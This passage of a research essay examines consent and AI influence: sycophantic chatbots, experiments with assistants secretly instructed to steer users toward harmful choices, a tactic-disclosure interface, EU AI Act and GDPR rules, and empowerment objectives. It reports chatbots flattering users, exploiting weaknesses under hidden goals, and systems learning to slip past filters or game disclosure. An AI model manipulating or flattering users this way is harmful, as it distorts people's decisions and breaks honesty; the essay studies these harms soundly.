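One explanation is that actions have consequences a person can notice. Someone who sends a scripted message sees how her partner responds and can compare that with what she had hoped for, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy gets no similar feedback to show her that she is wrong. She judges the conversation by her new beliefs, which make the chatbot seem truthful, so she approves most of the conversations she most needs protection from.

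But the method may account for part of the contrast. The researchers identified distorted values and actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice will naturally give it fewer thumbs up. They could identify false beliefs without regret. The fall in approval is therefore weak evidence that people usually realize when they have acted against their values, because the count would mostly miss those who never realized it. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more worrying.

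The ratings are also limited because few users rate conversations, and those who do tend to pick unusually good or bad ones. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so it may reward a helpful answer that came before the misleading one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The conversations come from one company's product, and the analysis treats each one separately, so it cannot track a person over time.

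High ratings would matter less if companies corrected for them before training. Sharma and colleagues tested this with an Anthropic preference model, a model that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into replies that could distort a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a distorting one. Unlike users, the preference model evidently did not favour such replies, but it did little to counteract users' preference for them. The prompts were artificial and the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, so this is only a rough test.

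### Whether asking for guidance makes it legitimate

In the transcripts, people asked Claude "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and mostly accepted its answers with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This differs from the usual picture of manipulation, in which a system influences someone who is unaware of it. The most common way beliefs became distorted was that the user looked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it.

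This supports a serious objection to treating these conversations as a problem of consent, which is that asking for guidance is an exercise of autonomy. People rely on doctors, priests and friends, and a woman who wants help with a difficult message has decided how to use her time and whose judgement to trust. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They say that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships that give another person authority over them. They worry mainly about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

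The objection is persuasive about the user's request but less so about the chatbot's reply. A man who asks "am I wrong?" has agreed to hear an assessment of his conduct. A chatbot that would have taken his side whatever he had done has not given him one, so his consent does not cover its reply. This reasoning applies to much of the distortion of beliefs, where the user thinks he is getting an honest opinion. It does not apply to the woman who asks for a message and receives what she asked for. Her later regret at sending it does not prove that her request was invalid.

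*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) raises a doubt that also applies to her case. It argues that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, because people who lack autonomy can still appear to consent. One woman may be under outside pressure, perhaps from a violent partner, and state her decision firmly. Another may have left more and more of her decisions to the chatbot until she stopped forming her own reasons and could no longer bear to be undecided, yet be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Either woman would say yes if the chatbot asked whether she was happy with its help.

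They would look instead at how a decision came about: whether the person had real alternatives, whether the reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. These questions can distinguish between users who give the same rating. Suppose one woman tells Claude why she wants to end a relationship, rejects two drafts as too harsh and rewrites the third. Another asks Claude to write the message, replies "perfect" and comes back an hour later for the next one, as she has fifty times before. Both might click thumbs up, but the first has plainly made the decision herself, and there is reason to doubt that the second has.

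Xu and colleagues derive from this a rule for chatbots, "never treat agreement as authorization". Taken literally, the rule goes too far, because nobody could then permit a chatbot to do anything, and this would conflict with their own principle of supporting people's decisions. They also say that a system should treat a user's account of her situation as evidence and not as a symptom, so her satisfaction must count for something. A more defensible rule is that agreement is not enough when there are signs that the system or someone else has produced it. This is close to Beauchamp and Faden's condition that engineered influences must not control a person's consent.

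No one knows how many people are in the second woman's position. Xu and colleagues offer an ethical framework but no data. Anthropic found severe reliance on the chatbot in about 1 in 2,500 of the Claude conversations. Greater reliance was correlated with more signs of distortion, but this does not establish which caused the other. The analysis could not link one conversation to the next, so it would have missed people who handed over their decisions gradually.

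However, a chatbot that questions a request because the user seems to have stopped thinking for herself is overruling what she says she wants, and it will sometimes do this to people who have made a sensible choice to get help. To limit the harm, Xu and colleagues propose that the chatbot infer no more about the user than the reply requires, keep no lasting label for her, and let her dispute its assessment. They admit that current systems cannot reliably do everything the framework requires. Training on user feedback would add another obstacle, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's decisions may well be annoyed when it asks for her own reasons. If the company trains the chatbot on her thumbs-down ratings, it will learn to stop asking.

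## Telling people they are being influenced

The people who preferred a flattering model did not know that the researchers had set its stance in advance. An obvious remedy is to tell them. Informed consent already requires disclosing the material facts, and an adviser's aims and methods are material to anyone deciding whether to take its advice. If a person knows a system's aims and methods and still agrees, her consent may be sound again.

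### What developers tell their models

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. Anthropic adds, as a rule of thumb, that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

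In its rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. A year later it reorganized the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is doing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds the earlier prohibitions unchanged.

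Those prohibitions suit a propaganda campaign better than a hospital app that slightly slants its wording. The value of human agency fits the app better, but a model has to balance it against the other four values, and Mowshowitz notes that these values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

Written rules also do not guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

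### Whether the person would object

Anthropic's rule of thumb is close to a question that Blumenthal-Barby asks about doctors: what would the patient think of the influence if she found out about it? If she would object, the doctor should not use it. This tests hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if asked.

The test catches true statements that mislead, such as a survival rate chosen because it sounds better than the mortality rate. It also avoids the dispute over how to define manipulation, because it depends on the person's reaction rather than on how the influence is classified.

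But predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting her agreement. OpenAI makes this point in a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can, for instance, point out that she may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its forecast of her decision as one she has already made, because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be replacing her judgement with its own. So if the test predicts that she would object, the system has a good reason to stop, but predicting no objection does not authorize it to proceed.

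Even as a veto, the test is weak if the system can influence the person's reaction. In the earlier example, the system expected to gain 4 units with neutral wording and 8 with tailored wording. Suppose the hospital now tells every patient who agreed after tailored wording what the system did, and cancels the operation if she objects. If a fraction *r* of them object, the expected gain from tailoring is

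8 × (1 − *r*).

When more than half would object, this is below 4, so disclosure removes the incentive to tailor. If 60 percent object, tailoring earns only 3.2 units. But if the system can lower that share to 40 percent, tailoring earns 4.8 units and is worthwhile again. It could do so by describing the tailoring as a way to spare patients needless fear, or by spending the preceding weeks winning their trust. The rule would then have shifted the influence from the request for consent to the explanation that follows it.

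Another weakness of Anthropic's version is that it depends on what the model would be comfortable disclosing. A model that believed its harmful advice was good for the user, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot seemed to, might be comfortable disclosing its influence, and a user who wanted the encouragement might not object.

### Assistants with a hidden objective

Both companies' rules assume that a concealed purpose can do harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm it can do. They randomly assigned 233 people to get advice about either money or emotional problems from one of three assistants built on GPT-4o.

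Each person considered three imaginary situations. The financial ones involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. In each, one option met the stated needs and budget. The others were a product that probably did not exist, one with expensive features the buyer did not need, and one with a low initial price and ongoing fees. The emotional situations concerned low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option in these was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were for people to avoid it, vent or blame themselves.

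Participants rated the four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to benefit the user. The manipulative one had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for getting the user to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the best option. It also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. A third assistant had the same goal, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had a profile of the user's personality.

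| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper reports the figures in the first row inconsistently. Its abstract puts harmful switches at 35.8 percent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent with the hidden goal, a difference of about 27 points instead of 33. Both differences are large, but participants spent no money and were acting on a fictional person's needs. People may defend their own interests more carefully.

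Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because giving the assistant a list of manipulation tactics made hardly any difference to people's decisions. This slightly overstates the result, since the assistant without the list was still instructed to exploit people's weaknesses. But the result does show that a model with a reason to manipulate doesn't need to be given a list of tactics.

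Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial group, 86.8 percent said this of the assistant with only a hidden goal, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. Nearly half of the third assistant's replies about emotional problems tried to make the user feel good. Only 3.9 percent of its financial replies contained fabricated information, so a rule against lying would not have prevented most of the influence.

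Without being asked about ulterior motives, 13.2 percent of participants who took financial advice from the assistant with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9 percent of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. Yet the second group switched to harmful options almost as often as the first. This is weak evidence that noticing an influence may not stop it. People commented after making their choices, so they may have become suspicious too late, and the comparison is between groups, not between people who noticed and people who didn't.

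### Telling people that an AI is speaking

A company could disclose at least three different facts about the system that asks for a patient's consent:

- the speaker, by saying that an AI wrote the message
- the goal, by saying that the system scores higher if she agrees
- the tactic, by saying that it quoted the survival rate because patients like her respond well to it.

A label that identifies the speaker is the easiest to provide, because the company does not need to know anything about how the system influences people, but it is also the least effective. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others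 that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result for flattering advice.

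Arguably, a label should not weaken a good argument. Sound reasons for paying student athletes are just as sound when a machine writes them, so the result is not evidence that people were careless. It does show that a label does little to help people tell honest advice from advice with a hidden purpose, since both would carry the same label.

Labels do affect how people feel, as the lower satisfaction with Consent-GPT showed. For that reason alone, a patient may reasonably want to know that she is talking to a machine, even if knowing does not make her harder to persuade.

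### Exposing the tactics during a conversation

A much more detailed disclosure had a large effect. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows people during a conversation which tactics a chatbot is using on them and what it may be trying to achieve.

Twelve people first saw a prototype. A panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had used overwhelmed them, and they rarely used it. Short tags under individual replies worked better. One participant reported feeling pushed by the chatbot, "but I didn't know how", until the tags made it clearer.

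In the final version, a notice interrupts the user after the chatbot's third reply. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. After that, the interface mostly stays in the background. It tags every manipulative reply, and the user can open the tag to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or false scarcity), how it might affect her, and the hidden goal it may serve. A summary covers the whole conversation.

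The main experiment had 488 participants in the United States. Each rated how true several statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, then chose a topic from those where they had expressed little belief and little confidence. They exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money. All the participants talked to the same chatbot, but only 238 had the interface.

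| Measure | Without the interface | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Increase in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Belief that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Belief that its advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The interface reduced the shift in belief by 78 percent. Without the interface, average belief in the chosen statement rose from about 37 to about 53, so people went from doubting the statement to leaning slightly towards it. With it, average belief ended at about 39. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction, adjusted for differences between topics, is about 8 to 16 points, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

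Another possible explanation is that people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report that it changed their minds. More importantly, no group used the interface with an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped people resist bad advice in particular or made them resist advice of any kind. A patient who distrusted everything a consent app told her would be safe from its slanted sentences, but she would also ignore its accurate account of the risks.

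The experiment also cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants learned about the goal and the tactics together, along with a general warning, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these components separately. The evidence therefore supports disclosing the goal and tactics together as the influence happens, but not yet disclosing either one alone. Telling a patient once, on a consent form, that the hospital profits from her agreement is very different from what the experiment tested.

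### When people learn only afterwards

At the end of the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues told all participants the chatbot's goal. Those who had chatted without the interface then lowered their ratings of the advice, often by more than the others did, but still rated it more highly than people who had seen the warnings during the conversation.

This bears on the test of whether a person would object if she learned of an influence. All the participants had used the same manipulative chatbot and knew its goal when they judged its advice, but their judgments differed. Those who learned the goal late may have already absorbed the advice. Another reason could be that the interface had given the others much more detail about how the chatbot worked on them. If either explanation is right, a person's reaction to discovering an influence depends on when and how she is told, so a system that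 predicts her reaction can choose among several possible ones.

The researchers did not ask people to rate the original statement again after the revelation, so nobody knows whether late disclosure would have reversed the 15-point shift or only lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. This matters for consent because a patient who discovers after an operation that an app tailored its wording may be angry with the hospital but remain convinced that she wanted the operation.

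### Whether knowing is enough to resist

Judging by the messages they wrote after the warnings began, many participants did not try to resist. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from users of the interface, placing a few in more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Carried on without resistance | 40.5% |
| Argued with the content of the advice | 28.4% |
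| Asked for a different kind of answer, or refused something | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

These figures include messages sent before the first warning, so they somewhat understate how often people resisted once they had been warned. But in their replies, people seldom used the interface's most distinctive information, which was about the chatbot's possible motives. They were about six times as likely to dispute what the chatbot said as to question why it might be saying it.

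People who carried on without resisting tended to shift further towards the chatbot's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who disputed what the chatbot said tended to shift less. Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably associated with which way a person's belief moved. This doesn't prove that arguing protects people, because those who are hard to persuade are probably also more inclined to argue.

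The interface also lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on human advisers in which disclosure backfired. People sometimes gave biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

Knowing about an influence should help most when the influence depends on a mistaken belief about the speaker. Someone who accepts investment advice because she thinks it is impartial loses that reason once she learns it is not. Other influences persist after disclosure, as Lord Nicholls recognized in *Etridge*. A wife may know exactly why her husband wants her signature and still be afraid to refuse him. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot for her decisions may be in a similar position.

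### Who would supply the warning

The DISARM experiment also tested disclosure under unusually favourable conditions. Before every reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan naming its goal and the tactic it was about to use, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. A real manipulator would not provide such a plan, and a system that had drifted into tailoring its wording during training might not have an explicit one.

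The alternative is to detect tactics from the text of the conversation, which Smith and colleagues tried and abandoned. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored only 0.01 to 0.11 against theirs. If trained researchers often disagree about which sentences are manipulative, warnings based on such labels would often be wrong, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

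The chatbot was also easier to resist than a system trained to win agreement would be. It had instructions to back off when a user objected and to drop any tactic after three uses, and it had not been trained against people who could see the warnings. A system rewarded for winning agreement despite disclosure would learn to favour tactics the interface missed, much as the booking chatbot found a way around its filter.

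Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. They recommend making it easy to leave, and they want the system to respond when a user objects, for instance by dropping its hidden objective or presenting competing views. They also suggest using the chatbot's plan to detect a manipulative reply and stop it before the user sees it. If a company has that much access, stopping the reply is better than labelling it. Disclosure is more useful for goals that a company may legitimately keep, such as selling its own product, because the user can then decide whether she wants advice from a seller.

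## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, bans some manipulative AI systems outright, whereas a warning would leave users to resist them on their own. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits putting these systems on the EU market or using them professionally there. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

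### What the ban requires

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this ban, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
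- their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour
- they do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision"
- the person therefore makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made
- the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the EU's executive interprets these conditions. Its interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

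The Commission says that no human needs to have intended the manipulation for the ban to apply, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give it better feedback when it uses them. The ban can therefore cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval. It can also cover influence that Faden and Beauchamp's account leaves out because nobody meant to exert it. It does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

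The Commission interprets an informed decision as one in which a person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect her behaviour. A patient could therefore know everything about an operation and still not make an informed decision, because she didn't know that an app chose its wording to win her agreement. The ban applies only if the system substantially impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so a slight nudge would not be enough.

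Determining whether the person would have decided differently raises the familiar problem of the inaction baseline. The Commission makes this easier by asking only whether the technique is likely to change the decision, usually for an average member of the group it targets. Authorities may also rely on scientific evidence about how a system affects people, which could include a comparison between patients who received different wording. If the manipulation is highly personalized, they may examine its effect on a particular person instead.

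### An example inside the ban and one outside it

The European Commission describes a wellbeing chatbot that its provider designed to encourage healthy habits. It exploits users' individual weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. Suppose one such user is a man who dreads disappointing the chatbot. Playing on his dread is a manipulative technique, and it has the effect of distorting his behaviour, whatever the provider intended. It impairs his ability to weigh the danger, so he trains when he would otherwise have rested, and he is reasonably likely to have a heart attack. All the ban's conditions hold, so it applies unless the provider took proper steps to prevent this.

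In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Even if the chatbot meets every other condition for the ban, it does not meet the harm condition, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. The Commission does not say that the users agreed to these techniques, and its reasoning would allow the chatbot even if they had not.

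The ban differs from a consent constraint mainly in requiring harm. Suppose an AI system manipulates a Jehovah's Witness into accepting a transfusion that saves his life. A consent constraint would forbid the transfusion because the decision was not really his. Under the AI Act, an authority would have to show that the transfusion caused him significant harm, perhaps psychological. The hospital's tailored wording raises the same difficulty, because if the operation is medically sound, it is hard to identify how the patients persuaded by that wording were harmed.

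EU consumer law can fill part of this gap. It prohibits practices likely to lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, even if the practices cause no significant harm. But it covers only dealings between businesses and consumers.

### Whether agreeing to be influenced makes it lawful

Article 5(1)(a) contains no exception for people who consent. Consent matters mainly because it helps separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. It considers the system lawful if it operates transparently and users freely choose it, knowing how it works. But learning a language faster harms nobody, so the ban would not apply even without the users' consent.

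Medical treatment is a better test because it can carry serious risks. A draft of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 allowed subliminal techniques for approved therapeutic purposes if the patient gave specific informed consent. The final law dropped this exception from the article. Instead, according to the explanatory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease. The treatment must comply with the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but does not create an exception by itself. The patient's consent therefore helps make the treatment lawful, but only alongside the other medical safeguards.

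Outside medicine, a person's agreement is most likely to keep a system from falling under the ban if she gives it before the influence begins, knows the technique and remains able to stop. Her agreement is then good evidence that the technique does not impair her decision. If a man lets an app use techniques to keep him gambling, finds that he cannot resist them and loses his savings, his agreement would probably not keep the app from falling under the ban. The same recital extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

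A newer part of Article 5 makes consent decisive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The person depicted may never have used the system, so the law relies on consent in a case where the system has usually had no chance to influence the person giving it.

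### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU has a much more detailed rule on consent in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes (quoted in Fassiaux, 2023, *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). Websites often fail to meet this standard. Only 11.8 percent of sites in a 2020 study met the minimum requirements, though all of them used one of the five leading tools for collecting consent to cookies, which can track people online.

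France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because they made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. The authority cited studies in which fewer people consented when a "refuse all" button appeared on the first screen. It could infer from the behaviour of groups that the design had influenced users, without having to establish why any particular user had clicked "accept".

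The GDPR also addresses unequal power. Under recital 43, consent should not count where a clear imbalance between a person and an organization makes free consent unlikely, particularly if the organization is a public authority. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data. But it called dominance an important factor and required the company to prove that the consent was free, much as English law can require a trusted adviser to explain a suspicious transaction. A test based on market power could overlook a user who confides in a chatbot every day, because the company behind it may have great influence over her despite a small share of the market.

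Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make the earlier use of her data unlawful. It also cannot reverse the influence the company has already had by using those data, as the experiment with X's feed suggests.

A more basic limit is that this consent covers the use of data, not the influence itself. A user may validly allow a company to build a profile of her without agreeing to everything the company does with it. The European Commission says systems that meet data-protection standards are more likely to be engaging in lawful persuasion. Compliance is a reasonable first indication, but a chatbot could follow every data rule and still flatter its users into bad decisions.

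### Slow changes in what people want

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. They fear that the ban would not cover a system that distorts someone's preferences now but affects her behaviour only much later, and they propose also banning the purposeful distortion of preferences.

They were writing about the June 2023 draft. The final text still refers only to behaviour and decisions, but their criticism is weaker now because Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time. The European Commission also includes the formation of opinions and beliefs in its account of impaired decision-making, and says the ban does not depend on when the harm appears. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it and may lead some to suicidal behaviour. A slow change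 in preferences can therefore fall under the ban if it is likely to end in a seriously harmful decision.

The ban still does not cover a change that never leads to such a decision. Someone might gradually lose interest in her friends and come to prefer evenings with a chatbot, without making any single choice that an authority could call significantly harmful. Fassiaux also finds that EU rules do not sufficiently address the long-term effects of commercial AI on people's autonomy.

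Proving such a change would be difficult. Unlike decisions, which usually leave a record, preferences have to be inferred, and people's tastes also change for other reasons. Even the researchers who detected shifts in opinion on X could not have identified which users would have thought differently without the algorithm. The proposed ban would also be very broad, because Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any conscious or unconscious process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Advertisers often try to change such feelings, so authorities would need a workable test of when advertising distorts them.

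They have identified a real gap, but a ban with heavy fines is probably a poor way to close it. A duty to measure effects across many users would suit the problem better. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommender systems. Regulators could ask these companies for randomized comparisons of what their users come to want, without anyone having to prove what had happened to a particular person.

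### When nobody can know how a system will change

A new user cannot learn what she is agreeing to from measurements of past effects. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) points out that some AI systems can change how they operate over time. Nobody can know at the moment of consent what such a system will later do, so fully informed consent to it is impossible. The article calls this the problem of radical ignorance.

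It then points out that people also face radical ignorance in other settings, and in some of these they still seem able to give valid consent. The proposed explanation is that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy. Clinical trials may be an example. A volunteer cannot know what an untested drug will do to her, but an ethics committee has reviewed the risks and she can leave the trial. A user who accepts an AI company's terms of service usually has no comparable body protecting her interests.

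This usefully corrects the idea that longer disclosures will make consent valid, because no document can describe what nobody knows. But influence is a different problem from ignorance. The volunteer's right to leave protects her from an unpleasant surprise as long as the drug does not also make her want to stay. An AI system may change its user's wishes as well as its own behaviour, so an institution would have to watch for both changes and intervene even when the user had no complaint.

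The AI Act requires something like a research ethics procedure for tests of AI systems under real-world conditions. Participants must learn about every aspect of the test that is relevant to their decision to take part. The Act defines informed consent only for these participants, and ordinary users have to rely mostly on regulators for institutional support.

### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

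The ban took effect in February 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it only on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, which would probably include a hospital's consent app built on another company's model.

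Many member states were slow to prepare. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Since August 2026, chatbots must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, although experiments suggest that such labels do little to reduce persuasion.

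The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the banned practices, considered addictive design and AI companions. It concluded that existing law already covers the most harmful cases and that the Commission should monitor the rest. Most member states that took part in the consultation also saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had no experience of enforcing it. Their inexperience is a sensible reason to wait, but it doesn't show that the ban works.

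On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions.

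The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban dark patterns, design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. The rules on addictive design could also reduce the gap that Franklin and colleagues identified. If a law prohibits a feature because it tends to create a habit, an authority can act without proving that any particular user's preferences have changed. How far the proposal achieves this depends on its wording, which could still change. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues see significant advances but say that parts of the text need clarification or substantial improvement.

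Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a serious objection to any protection that users must turn on themselves, because an AI system can influence whether they do.

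## Assistance that protects a person's ability to choose

Some researchers have proposed objectives for AI systems that protect a person's ability to choose and refuse. She does not have to switch this protection on, and less depends on whether she says "yes". The simplest of these objectives rewards an assistant for keeping many outcomes within her reach.

### Empowerment as a measure of control

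Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions can affect what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed training assistants to increase it, because assistants that infer a person's goal sometimes get it wrong. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors for someone who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers her goal may guess wrong and open only door B. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she could not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

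The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. Let *A* be the sequence of actions the person takes over *T* steps, and *S* the state of the world at the end. Her empowerment in a starting state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S* | *s*),

where the maximum covers every way of choosing among the possible actions. The mutual information *I* is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once you know her actions. Engineers call its maximum the channel capacity, and use it to describe how much information a telephone line can carry.

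Suppose a woman can choose any of eight rooms and reliably reach it. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If somebody locks four of the rooms, it falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so an assistant trained to increase her empowerment has a reason to unlock them.

Now suppose the assistant leaves every door open but persuades her to want only the kitchen. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because the maximum covers everything she could do, however unlikely she is to do it. Empowerment therefore falls if the assistant locks a door, but not if it changes what she wants. Likewise, if a consent app talks a patient into an operation, her empowerment stays the same because she can still press "no".

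A later version of the measure does register the change. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) calculate "effective empowerment" from what the person actually does. If the woman visits all eight rooms equally often, she scores 3 bits, and if she only goes to the kitchen, she scores 0. But she would also score 0 if she had always preferred the kitchen and nobody had influenced her. An assistant that aimed to raise her score and could affect her habits would then have a reason to weaken a preference that was entirely her own.

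### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

In both papers' experiments, the assistant removes obstacles for someone whose goals it does not try to change. Du and colleagues first placed a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see her goal. Over 100 trials, an assistant that chose between two candidate goals always got her to the true goal if it was one of the two. The success rate fell to 55 percent when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50 percent when the assistant had to consider every square. The assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clue to her goal.

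The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but its caution lengthened the journey to an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 for the assistant that had the right goal on its short list.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" program could override their commands. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained partly on a rough substitute for empowerment and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33 percent of the rounds with the first copilot and 17 percent with the second.

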